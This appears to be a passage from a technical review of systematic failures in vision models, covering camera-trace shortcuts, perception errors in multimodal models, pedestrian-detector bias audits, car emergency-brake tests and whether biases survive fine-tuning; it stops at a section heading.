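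There is less evidence for the spurious features. The researchers showed results for just two classes. These results show what the network relies on, but the researchers did not measure how often this causes it to miss a clean freight car or mistake another graffiti-covered object for one. People also have to interpret each feature by looking at pictures. The approach is most promising for failures that a test set cannot reveal, as when almost every freight car in an ImageNet class has graffiti.

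### Traces of the camera

Encoders can pick up spurious features that people can't see, such as the faint traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of frozen encoders. The classifiers could predict an image's JPEG compression settings and the camera that took it far better than chance.

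The likely reason is that people photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, pictures about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures about plots of land. The traces that cameras and their settings leave in images therefore help a model predict the subject, and they may be easier to learn than the subject's appearance.

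To measure whether these traces affect recognition, the researchers classified each test image by its most similar training images. In one version, the training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG settings, and all others had different settings. In another, the images of the wrong classes had the matching settings. An encoder unaffected by JPEG settings would be equally accurate in both, so the gap between the two scores measures how much the settings affect its accuracy.

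The gap was larger for encoders trained on ImageNet-21k than for those trained on ImageNet-1k. JPEG settings are also more closely associated with the classes in ImageNet-21k (0.067) than in ImageNet-1k (0.047), on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Both values are low, and the training methods differed slightly, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence.

Stojnić and colleagues therefore controlled the association between JPEG settings and class. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the training images. In each version of the dataset, they gave a chosen share of the images the settings assigned to their class and gave the rest random settings. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

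When the settings were entirely random, the network's output contained almost no information about them. As the association grew stronger, the output contained more information about the settings, and they interfered more with classification. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although the researchers had changed neither. Strong associations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same artificial association, so a developer who tested only on images from the same source would have seen an improvement.

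Associations between camera settings and subject in the training images also affected recognition. Researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, in which these associations were strong, natural or weak, and trained networks on them with CLIP's method. Training on the strong set made the networks more distractible and worse at recognition. Recognition was best after training on the weak set.

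Training a ResNet-50 with colour-change, blurring and greyscale augmentations together made it much less sensitive to both compression and camera. Some of these augmentations also raised the error ratio for pose in the ImageNet-X experiments, so developers may face a trade-off between the two failures.

Failures that depend on the camera are hard to find with most search methods because a person looking at a group of misclassified photographs cannot see which camera took them. If the image files record the camera model, an engineer can still test for these failures by treating the camera model as one more attribute.

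### Do current multimodal models still make such mistakes?

Most of these findings concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. Current multimodal models combine a vision encoder with a large language model and can answer open-ended questions about a picture. They are far more capable, but visual perception is still a weak point.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. 58% of the questions include an image, and all of them come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

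Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Occlusion was again a factor, contributing to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question, often where objects overlapped, such as keys bunched on a ring.

A language model assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked them. A second language model chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed almost the same share of errors to perception. The percentages still do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly.

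The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the stricter standard on 90% of the vision groups, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. Longer reasoning helped little on vision tasks. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 98% to 55%, but its vision score only from 70% to 67%. This suggests that the model often fails to extract the relevant detail from the image, and that further reasoning cannot recover it. It is unclear from this experiment whether the vision encoder loses the detail or the language model fails to use it.

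These errors are less systematic than the failure on women in hats. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four similar questions, it usually got only one wrong. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. "Counting objects" is a real weakness, but the category is too broad to predict which pictures a model will get wrong.

Other recent tests support the general finding. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 multimodal models by cause and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from models failing to infer something the picture implied but did not show. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 perception questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses in current models.

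### Attributes, effects and causes

The evidence for what causes these failures is much weaker than the evidence that they occur. Most failures in the table fit a common cause (rare examples, spurious correlations or wrong labels), but researchers usually inferred the cause from the pattern of errors. The camera findings are the main exception, because Stojnić and colleagues changed the association in the training data and measured the result.

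| Attribute | Model | Size of effect | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman wearing a hat | ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k | 69% errors, compared with 5.6% overall | Overlapping labels: the hat counts as an "artifact" |
| Car interiors, race cars | ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | Not measured reliably; 15 images in the group of interiors | Few training examples |
| Person holding a tench; coat colour of a red wolf | ImageNet classifier | Lower accuracy on images matching the "hard" caption | Spurious correlation |
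| Unusual texture or subcategory, occlusion | Vision transformer; similar pattern in most models tested | About twice the average error rate | Unclear; wrong labels may explain part of it |
| Multiple objects | ResNet-50, trained with labels | About twice the average error rate, based on 41 images | Possibly one label for an image of several objects |
| Graffiti on freight cars, feeders near hummingbirds | ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | Strong internal link; error rate not measured | Spurious correlation |
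| JPEG settings and camera | Encoders trained on ImageNet or LAION | Grows with the association in the training data | Spurious correlation, confirmed by retraining |
| Position and direction; number of objects | 18 multimodal models | 31% and 23% of wrong answers | Unknown |

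## What do models for roads and railways miss?

Gannamaneni and colleagues used the search that exposed the hat problem on three models that detect pedestrians in street and railway scenes. The results suggested that the models do worse on pedestrians who are partly hidden, wear dark clothing, have dark skin or are young. Any of these weaknesses would be serious in a vehicle, but the evidence depends on CLIP's labels, some of which were wrong about half the time.

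### The worst slices in three pedestrian models

Faster R-CNN draws a box around each pedestrian, SETR marks the pixels that belong to people, and Panoptic-FCN also separates one person from the next. Anyone can download the first two. An industrial partner trained the third on a large private dataset, and the researchers had no further details of its training.

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, SETR on 3,475 street scenes from Cityscapes, and Panoptic-FCN on 8,500 railway scenes from RailSem19. Cityscapes and RailSem19 are small, so the researchers included the images meant for training. SETR and Panoptic-FCN had therefore probably trained on many of the test images, which usually makes a model look better than it is. All three models were scored on how well the predicted area overlapped the true one, so a pedestrian whom a model found but outlined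 badly can count as missed.

The researchers had removed very small pedestrians before the search, partly because CLIP cannot label them reliably. They also argued that small figures are usually far away and so matter less for braking, but this argument is weaker for trains, which take much longer distances to stop than cars. The filter also removes more children than adults at any given distance. It left roughly 2,240 pedestrians from BDD100K, 7,470 from Cityscapes and 2,120 from RailSem19.

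The table lists the five worst slices for each model. The error rates are corrected for CLIP's mistakes, and the pedestrian counts probably are too, like the counts in the CelebA results.

| Model and dataset | Average error rate | Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
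| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin, adult | 690 | 10.5% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin, female | 349 | 9.0% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin, not blurry | 766 | 7.8% |
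| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin | 997 | 5.9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, not blurry | 349 | 91.0% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Dark skin, dark clothing | 405 | 88.2% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, not a construction worker | 510 | 87.2% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young | 541 | 86.6% |

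Gannamaneni and colleagues link the pattern to lighting. BDD100K has many night scenes and Cityscapes has many grey ones, and their worst slices involve occlusion, dark clothing and dark skin. RailSem19 is brighter, and its worst slices mostly involve age. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by searching day and night images separately.

### How much of this is due to CLIP's labels?

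The correction for wrong labels works by enlarging the difference between two observed error rates, that of the pedestrians CLIP tagged with an attribute and that of the others. Subtracting one of its two mixture equations from the other shows by how much:

$$e_S-e_{\neg S}=\frac{e_C-e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1}$$

The left side is the estimated true gap, and the numerator on the right is the observed gap. As before, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of tagged and untagged pedestrians whom CLIP labelled correctly. The next table gives both for the relevant attributes.

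| Dataset | Attribute | $p$ | $q$ | Correction multiplies the observed gap by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Not blurry | 0.48 | 0.71 | 5.3 |
| BDD100K | Dark clothing | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| BDD100K | Dark skin | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Cityscapes | Dark skin | 0.55 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| RailSem19 | Young | 0.42 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| RailSem19 | Dark skin | 0.56 | 0.89 | 2.2 |

The BDD100K results are the least trustworthy. All five slices include "not blurry", which is odd, because a detector should find a sharp figure more easily than a blurred one. Fewer than half of the crops with that tag were sharp. The published figures imply that the observed error rates of the two groups differed by only about two percentage points, roughly twice the standard error. In a search over many attributes, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the correction then multiplied it by five. If the tag's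 precision were six points (one standard deviation) higher or lower, the corrected rate of 12.6% would fall to about 11% or rise to about 16%.

The figures also contradict each other. A slice of 773 pedestrians with an error rate of 12.6% contains about 98 errors, but in the same table the 508 of them in dark clothing account for about 107. A subset cannot contain more errors than the whole slice, so at least one rate must be wrong. It is probably the rate for the pair, because the search corrects for both attributes at once and the enlargements compound.

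Occlusion and dark clothing may still be real weaknesses of this detector. The occlusion labels came with the dataset, not from CLIP, and about three-quarters of the clothing tags were correct. But both attributes appear in the list only in combination with "not blurry", so the published rates of 21% and 22% can't be used to estimate how often the detector misses such people. An engineer could get a better estimate for occlusion by dropping the blur column and recounting the errors.

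The evidence of a problem is stronger for Cityscapes. By the same backward calculation, the observed error rate was about 3.6% among pedestrians tagged as dark-skinned and 1.1% among the others, a gap too large to be due to chance. But only about 55% of the tagged pedestrians had dark skin. CLIP must have tagged the rest for some other reason, such as standing in shadow. If shadow also makes people hard for SETR to detect, the correction attributes an effect of lighting to skin colour.

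A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that skin colour has no effect of its own, and that SETR misses 3.6% of everyone CLIP tagged and 1.1% of everyone else. CLIP tagged an estimated 71% of the dark-skinned pedestrians, so the error rate for dark-skinned pedestrians as a whole would be

$$0.71\times3.6\%+0.29\times1.1\%\approx2.9\%$$

This is half the published 5.9%, though still about twice the average. The true figure could lie between the two or outside them. The slice for dark-skinned adults implies about 72 errors, more than the 59 implied for the whole dark-skinned group, which is the same flaw as in the BDD100K slice for dark clothing. To settle the question, people would have to relabel the skin colour of the tagged pedestrians and compare those in similar light.

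On RailSem19, the correction visibly went too far. The paper's table lists an error rate of 100% for young pedestrians with dark skin, but it also lists this rate as 46 points above the average of 64.4%, which would be about 110%. The researchers or their program seem to have capped the impossible figure at 100%.

The finding for young pedestrians in general is also shaky. CLIP seems to have tagged about 58% of the pedestrians as young, when only about a quarter were. The observed error rate was about 69% for those tagged as young and 58% for the rest, and the correction raised the 69% to 87%. If the adults CLIP mistook for young people are just as hard for the model, perhaps because they are slight or far away, the error rate for young pedestrians is about 69%, only a few points above the average.

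For the railway model, the average error rate is the more worrying number. Panoptic-FCN failed on 64% of the pedestrians, even though the researchers had removed the smallest ones and the dataset was part of its training data. Some of these failures were probably poor outlines rather than complete misses. The search normally reports only slices with at least 1.5 times the average error rate, which would have been 97% here, so the researchers lowered the limit to the average. Slice discovery is of limited use for a model like this, because a team would first have to find out why it fails on most people.

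### Age, skin colour and gender when people do the labelling

Labels made by people avoid most of these problems. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight downloadable pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, including BDD100K. Four of the detectors were general object detectors and four were built for pedestrians. Two annotators labelled gender and age, and a third person settled disagreements. Earlier researchers had labelled skin colour for BDD100K. The study left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall and those more than slightly hidden, so it too covers only the easier cases.

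The first version reported that the detectors missed children more often than adults, by 19.67 percentage points, and dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 points. The second finding gave the paper its original title. In a later version, titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap for children is almost the same, at 20.14 points, but the detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people, by a statistically insignificant 0.44 points. Both versions use 3,513 skin-colour labels, so the change in the skin-colour result probably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors. Gannamaneni and colleagues still cite the paper under its original title.

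The table gives the share of pedestrians that each detector missed, according to the later version.

| Detector | Type | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
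| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

The result for children is about as solid as any in this field. Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. Li and colleagues also compared the two groups for each detector on each dataset, and the difference was significant in 30 of 32 cases. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that an earlier generation of detectors also performed clearly worse on children.

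The cause is less certain. Children take up less of the picture, and Li and colleagues show that the pedestrians every detector missed tended to be small. But they did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so their data cannot show whether anything besides size matters. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians labelled for age were children. If children were as rare in the training data, the detectors had few examples to learn from.

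The size of the gap between adults and children is a poor guide for choosing a detector. CSP has the smallest gap, at 12.7 points, but misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.8 points but misses only about a quarter of children. Faster R-CNN is therefore the better choice for protecting children, even though it is less fair by this measure.

The average of 0.44 points for skin colour combines two opposite patterns. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, and the difference was significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, but none of those differences was significant. The evidence for the general detectors is also limited, because each missed only 24 to 35 of the 789 dark-skinned people. These results do not support the original title, but they do not prove that skin colour makes no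 difference either.

The detectors' average miss rate rose at night from 19% to 38% for adults and from 41% to 63% for children, although the figure for children comes from only about 71 of them. By day, the detectors missed 17% of both men and women, but at night they missed 33% of men and 37% of women, a difference that was significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues do not explain this difference. Clothing or height could be responsible, but they recorded neither.

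Their finding about rain is less well supported. They write that rain may reduce the bias against children, because three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant difference in wet weather. But the average gap was almost the same, at 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only 20 children. With so few children, even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

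### Do the two sets of results agree?

Both studies tested a version of Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, though with different encoders, and their results on skin colour agree. CLIP's skin-colour tags were better on BDD100K than on the other two datasets, so the search by Gannamaneni and colleagues had a fair chance of finding a weakness on dark-skinned people, but none of its five worst slices involves skin colour. The Cityscapes finding can't be checked in the same way, because Li and colleagues had skin-colour labels only for BDD100K.

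The two studies seem to conflict on age. Li and colleagues found that children were the group most at risk, but the worst slices from the search on BDD100K included "adult" and not "young". Part of the reason may be that SliceLine penalises small slices. Children made up 2.9% of the BDD100K pedestrians whom Li and colleagues labelled for age. If they were as rare among the pedestrians that Gannamaneni and colleagues searched, the detector's error rate on children would have had to be nearly four times the average for "young" to reach the top five. The search also left out the smallest pedestrians, who probably included many of the children whom the detector missed. So the absence of "young" from the list is not evidence that this detector detects children well.

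### Reflective clothing and automatic brakes

All of these tests used stored photographs, and a car has to act on what its cameras and other sensors pick up. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested the automatic emergency brakes of six current cars in the dark. The cars were a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, describes the results:

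| Dummy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars braked in time |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothing | Almost all braked too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | All six cars recognised the child |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Almost all failed |

When a child in reflective clothing ran into the road from behind a parked car, only the Mercedes recognised the child.

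This is nearly the reverse of what the photo audits would lead an engineer to expect. In those audits, dark clothing was the suspected weakness and "bright" was the only alternative, so a reflective jacket would have fallen into the group that was supposed to be easy. The closest match to reflective workwear in any of the lists was "construction worker" in the railway audit, which was not among the worst slices. But reflective strips stand out mainly when headlights shine on them at night, and RailSem19 consists largely of brighter scenes. An audit can therefore list the right category of clothing and still miss the failure.

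The track test also makes causes easier to identify than photographs do, because testers can send the same dummy across the same road in different clothes while distance, size and background stay the same. For the adult dummy, the change from a vest to work clothing is therefore a good candidate for the cause of the difference in results. For the child dummy, ADAC changed both the clothing and the school bag, so either could have contributed.

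ADAC modelled its test on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, but set a separate reference speed for each car. The results therefore cannot be used to rank the cars, because one that failed at a higher speed may not be worse than one that passed at a lower speed. Euro NCAP's prescribed scenarios do not yet include this kind of reflective clothing, so a car can do well in them without being tested on it.

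ADAC suspects that the fault lies less in the sensors than in the software that classifies road users, and that updates could fix many of the problems. The results fit this idea, since the same cars recognised a child in dark clothing, who reflects much less light. One possibility is that headlights turn the reflective strips into bright shapes that no longer look like a person to the software. The test measured only whether and when the cars reacted, however, and the sensors could also be at fault if the glare from the strips hides the rest of the body. (ADAC still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see.)

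The American motoring club AAA (2025) had more mixed results the previous year, when it tested a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 on a closed course in California. A robotic adult dummy, in ordinary or high-visibility clothing, crossed in front of each car as it approached at 25 miles per hour, by day and by night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive engineering research, said recent improvements in such systems were promising, but that their uneven performance with high-visibility clothing called for further refinement and testing.

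The two tests suggest that reflective clothing is a weak point of many current systems, but an avoidable one. The Mercedes coped with the hardest of the child scenarios, and all six of ADAC's cars handled a dummy in an ordinary vest. The type of clothing seems to matter, and the position of the strips may too. Both tests were small, with ten cars between them, and used dummies that may reflect light differently from a person in the same clothes.

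Neither test's results can be traced to a particular checkpoint, because the carmakers do not publish their models and an emergency brake combines sensors, one or more networks and rules that decide when to brake. ADAC found a systematic failure of these whole systems, meaning that a nameable attribute made them fail far more often. Outsiders cannot tell whether the encoder lost the information about the pedestrian or a later step discarded a correct detection. They also cannot tell whether several makers started from the same pretrained network, used similar training data, or ran into the same difficulty independently.

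## Do failures survive fine-tuning on a new task?

Experiments show that a checkpoint's systematic failures can survive fine-tuning, but whether they do depends heavily on what the new images contain. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) had warned that many later tasks could inherit a flaw from a single encoder. A hospital or carmaker that downloads a checkpoint usually trains at least part of the network on its own images before using it. If that training removed the failures, audits of published models would matter much less.

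### The linear argument

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain why a flaw can survive fine-tuning. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Let $w_0$ be the pretrained weights. The paper defines a bias as a pattern $v$ to which the model responds strongly, so that $|w_0^{\top}v|$ is large.

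Fine-tuning on an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1) changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\sigma(w^{\top}x_i)-y_i\right)x_i$$

where $\sigma(w^{\top}x_i)$ is the predicted probability and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Everything in front of the final $x_i$ is a single number, so each step only adds or subtracts a multiple of a training image. After any number of steps,

$$w=w_0+\sum_i a_i x_i$$

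for some numbers $a_i$. The sums that can be built in this way from the new images are called their span. Now take a pattern $u$ that is perpendicular to every new image, so that $u^{\top}x_i=0$. Then

$$w^{\top}u=w_0^{\top}u$$

and the model responds to $u$ exactly as it did before fine-tuning. For example, if one input value is zero in every new image, its weight never changes, whatever the pretrained model used it for.

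Such patterns always exist when there are fewer images than input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even 50,000 new images leave more than 100,000 dimensions untouched.

The argument is exact only for this simple case. A real pattern, such as a yellow patch in one corner, will overlap a little with some of the new images, so fine-tuning can change the model's response to it. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also weakens old sensitivities, and can do so substantially over a long training run.

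In a deep network, whether a failure survives depends partly on how the encoder is reused. If the encoder is frozen, its response to a pattern stays the same, and training a new output layer on images without that pattern doesn't teach the layer to cancel the response. Full fine-tuning can change the response even when the new images lack the pattern, because the weights involved may change for other reasons. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning can rotate the encoder, so the split between changed and unchanged directions may not hold, but also that the encoder may change relatively little if the new output layer starts with small weights.

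*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a small non-linear network in which fine-tuning learns a missing feature and leaves the pretrained ones intact. This is usually an advantage, since it lets the network learn from few new images. But the same process could presumably preserve an unwanted feature.

### From a yellow square to a tennis ball

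To create a bias they could control, Salman and colleagues first added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, without changing any labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other image collections without the squares. To measure the effect, they took test images that the adapted network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how many it then got wrong. They used a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet as a control, since a square can also cause mistakes by covering part of an object.

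The network with the planted bias made more of these mistakes on every new task, whether its pretrained weights were frozen or fully fine-tuned, though the increase was smaller with full fine-tuning. Adding the square to more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same for the adapted networks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a weak bias in a checkpoint will have a weak effect after fine-tuning.

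The next experiment used a more natural feature, the presence of a person. The researchers trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of cats and dogs without people. The presence of a person still influenced the network's answers much more than a control's.

For faces, they trained a network to sort CelebA photographs into "old" and "young", with the same skew towards old men and young women that Jain and colleagues used to test failure directions. The network learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young". It kept this association after fine-tuning on only women, half of them old and half young, and also after fine-tuning on a set balanced for both gender and age.

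Finally, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that nobody had planted. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" for images containing a round yellow shape and "chainlink fence" for images containing a chain-like pattern. When the researchers adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and pasted these shapes onto the test images, its predictions shifted strongly towards particular classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch showed no such shift, so the pasted shapes alone do not explain it.

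A pasted hat also skewed the answers of an adapted network, but not those of one trained from scratch. This suggests that sensitivity to hats can persist when a model is adapted to a new task, although this network is not the ViT-B/16 that missed women in hats.

| Inherited sensitivity | New training images | After frozen reuse | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | None with the square | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
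| Yellow square | Square added at random across all classes | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People suggest "dog" | 970 cats and dogs, no people | Persists | Persists |
| Men look "old", women look "young" | 10,000 faces, all women | Persists | Persists |
| Men look "old", women look "young" | 10,000 faces, half men and half women | Persists | Persists |
| Tennis ball, chainlink fence | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Persists | Persists |

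Nearly all of these results come from the small ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test with other architectures, the bias carried over reliably after frozen reuse, but every other architecture was less affected than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. The table may therefore understate how effective full fine-tuning usually is. The tests with pasted shapes also show what a network responds to, but they don't measure how often it fails on ordinary photographs, because few CIFAR-10 pictures contain anything like a chainlink fence across the image.

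### When new data overwrites the old bias

A year later, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family, and varied the fine-tuning data.

To get a strongly biased starting point, they trained one network only to recognise gender in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network to detect 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it.

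The network pretrained on gender was more biased than all three comparison networks for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), and no more biased for the other seven. Pretraining mattered more when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when gender was easier for a network to detect than the attribute. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise because they came from so few attributes. The estimate for correlation was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

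The number of new images also mattered. The gap between the gender-based network and a comparison network closed at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. The earrings figure is approximate, because earrings were still among the four affected attributes at 1,024 images. Networks trained from scratch were fairer when data was scarce, but much less accurate.

When the gap closes, the starting point no longer makes a difference, but the fine-tuned networks can all still be biased if the new data links the attribute to gender.

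Wang and Russakovsky therefore also tried changing that link. They took MoCo, a published self-supervised encoder, and fine-tuned it to detect eye bags on a dataset in which only 20% of the people with eye bags were women. They then raised that share, either by replacing images or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones. In the test set, the share stayed at 20%.

| Share of women among people with eye bags | AUC, images replaced | False-positive gap | AUC, images reweighted | False-positive gap |
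|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Replacing images worked better than reweighting, but reweighting needs no new photographs. The approach also worked on COCO, which has more varied scenes. For a network that detected chairs, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from 2.4 to 0.2 points without lowering AUC.

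These figures show that rebalancing reduces bias in the finished model, but not how much of the removed bias came from the checkpoint, because any network trained on the unbalanced new data would have learned to link eye bags with men.

Gaps in coverage inherited from pretraining also shrank with more fine-tuning data. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky defined a class that covered two attributes, such as "light hair" for blond and brown hair, and pretrained networks on only one of the two. After fine-tuning on 128 images, a network's AUC on the attribute missing from its pretraining was 0.124 lower than that of a network pretrained on that attribute. After 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036. When the missing attribute made up only 10% of the class's new examples, raising its share to 30% was enough for the network to catch up with the other in six of 12 cases with 128 images,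 and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

### How the two results fit together

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze most of the network. Freezing explains part of the difference. When the new data included yellow squares in every class, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training with most of the network frozen did not. However, the associations with people, gender, tennis balls and fences survived full fine-tuning as well.

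The content of the new images explains more than their number, because extra images help only if the bias causes errors on them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, over ten times as many as it took to close the gap for eye bags, yet the fence and tennis-ball biases survived. Too few of those images, if any, contain the patterns, so the network is hardly ever penalised for responding to them. In contrast, the datasets of Wang and Russakovsky included both men and women, so a network that relied on gender made mistakes during training, and each mistake pushed its weights towards a better rule.

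Fine-tuning on more images can even increase the difference in bias left by pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky selected COCO images in which the objects were closely correlated with gender, and fine-tuned two networks on them, one pretrained on gender and the other on outdoor scenes. The difference in bias between the two networks grew when the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers suspect that the new data was so skewed that the network kept benefiting from the spurious correlation.

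The link between gender and age persisted even after Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on 10,000 balanced faces, which still does not fit the other results. This may be because their network had already learned to predict age, partly from gender, before being fine-tuned on the same task. It may have made so few mistakes on the new images that fine-tuning changed it little. The network that Wang and Russakovsky pretrained on gender, by contrast, had not learned to detect eye bags before fine-tuning. The two teams also chose their training settings differently. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

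Both studies used convolutional networks with at most 50 layers. Current encoders are mostly vision transformers trained on far more data, and the newer evidence about them comes largely from medicine.

### The head that reads annotations

Hospitals often print a patient code or a site name in the corner of an X-ray. A classifier that relies on this text may fail at a hospital that labels its images differently. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that picks up such text. They examined a ViT-B/16 with 144 attention heads, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. An attention head controls how much each patch of the image contributes to the next step of the calculation.

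One attention head concentrated on a single patch far more than any other head did. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image, where the lungs are. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

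They then fine-tuned all the layers on chest X-rays. The head still attended more to the corner than to the lungs in 121 of the 123 images, and now did so in four others. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell only from about 36 to 29.

This apparently strong persistence comes from a mild test. The researchers fine-tuned on only 200 images, with a low learning rate that they reduced further for the earlier layers, which limited how much the weights could change. They also argue that the text still predicted the diagnosis in the new data, in which case training would not have penalized the network for using it. They propose repeating the experiment with the annotations removed, which would be a much better test.

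It is also unclear whether the head affects any diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a classifier that had already been fine-tuned on chest X-rays. This changed the prediction for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favoured the corner, and for 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads had no specific effect either. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifier makes little use of the text. The study shows that an internal mechanism survived fine-tuning, but not yet that a systematic failure did.

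### When fine-tuning strengthens a shortcut

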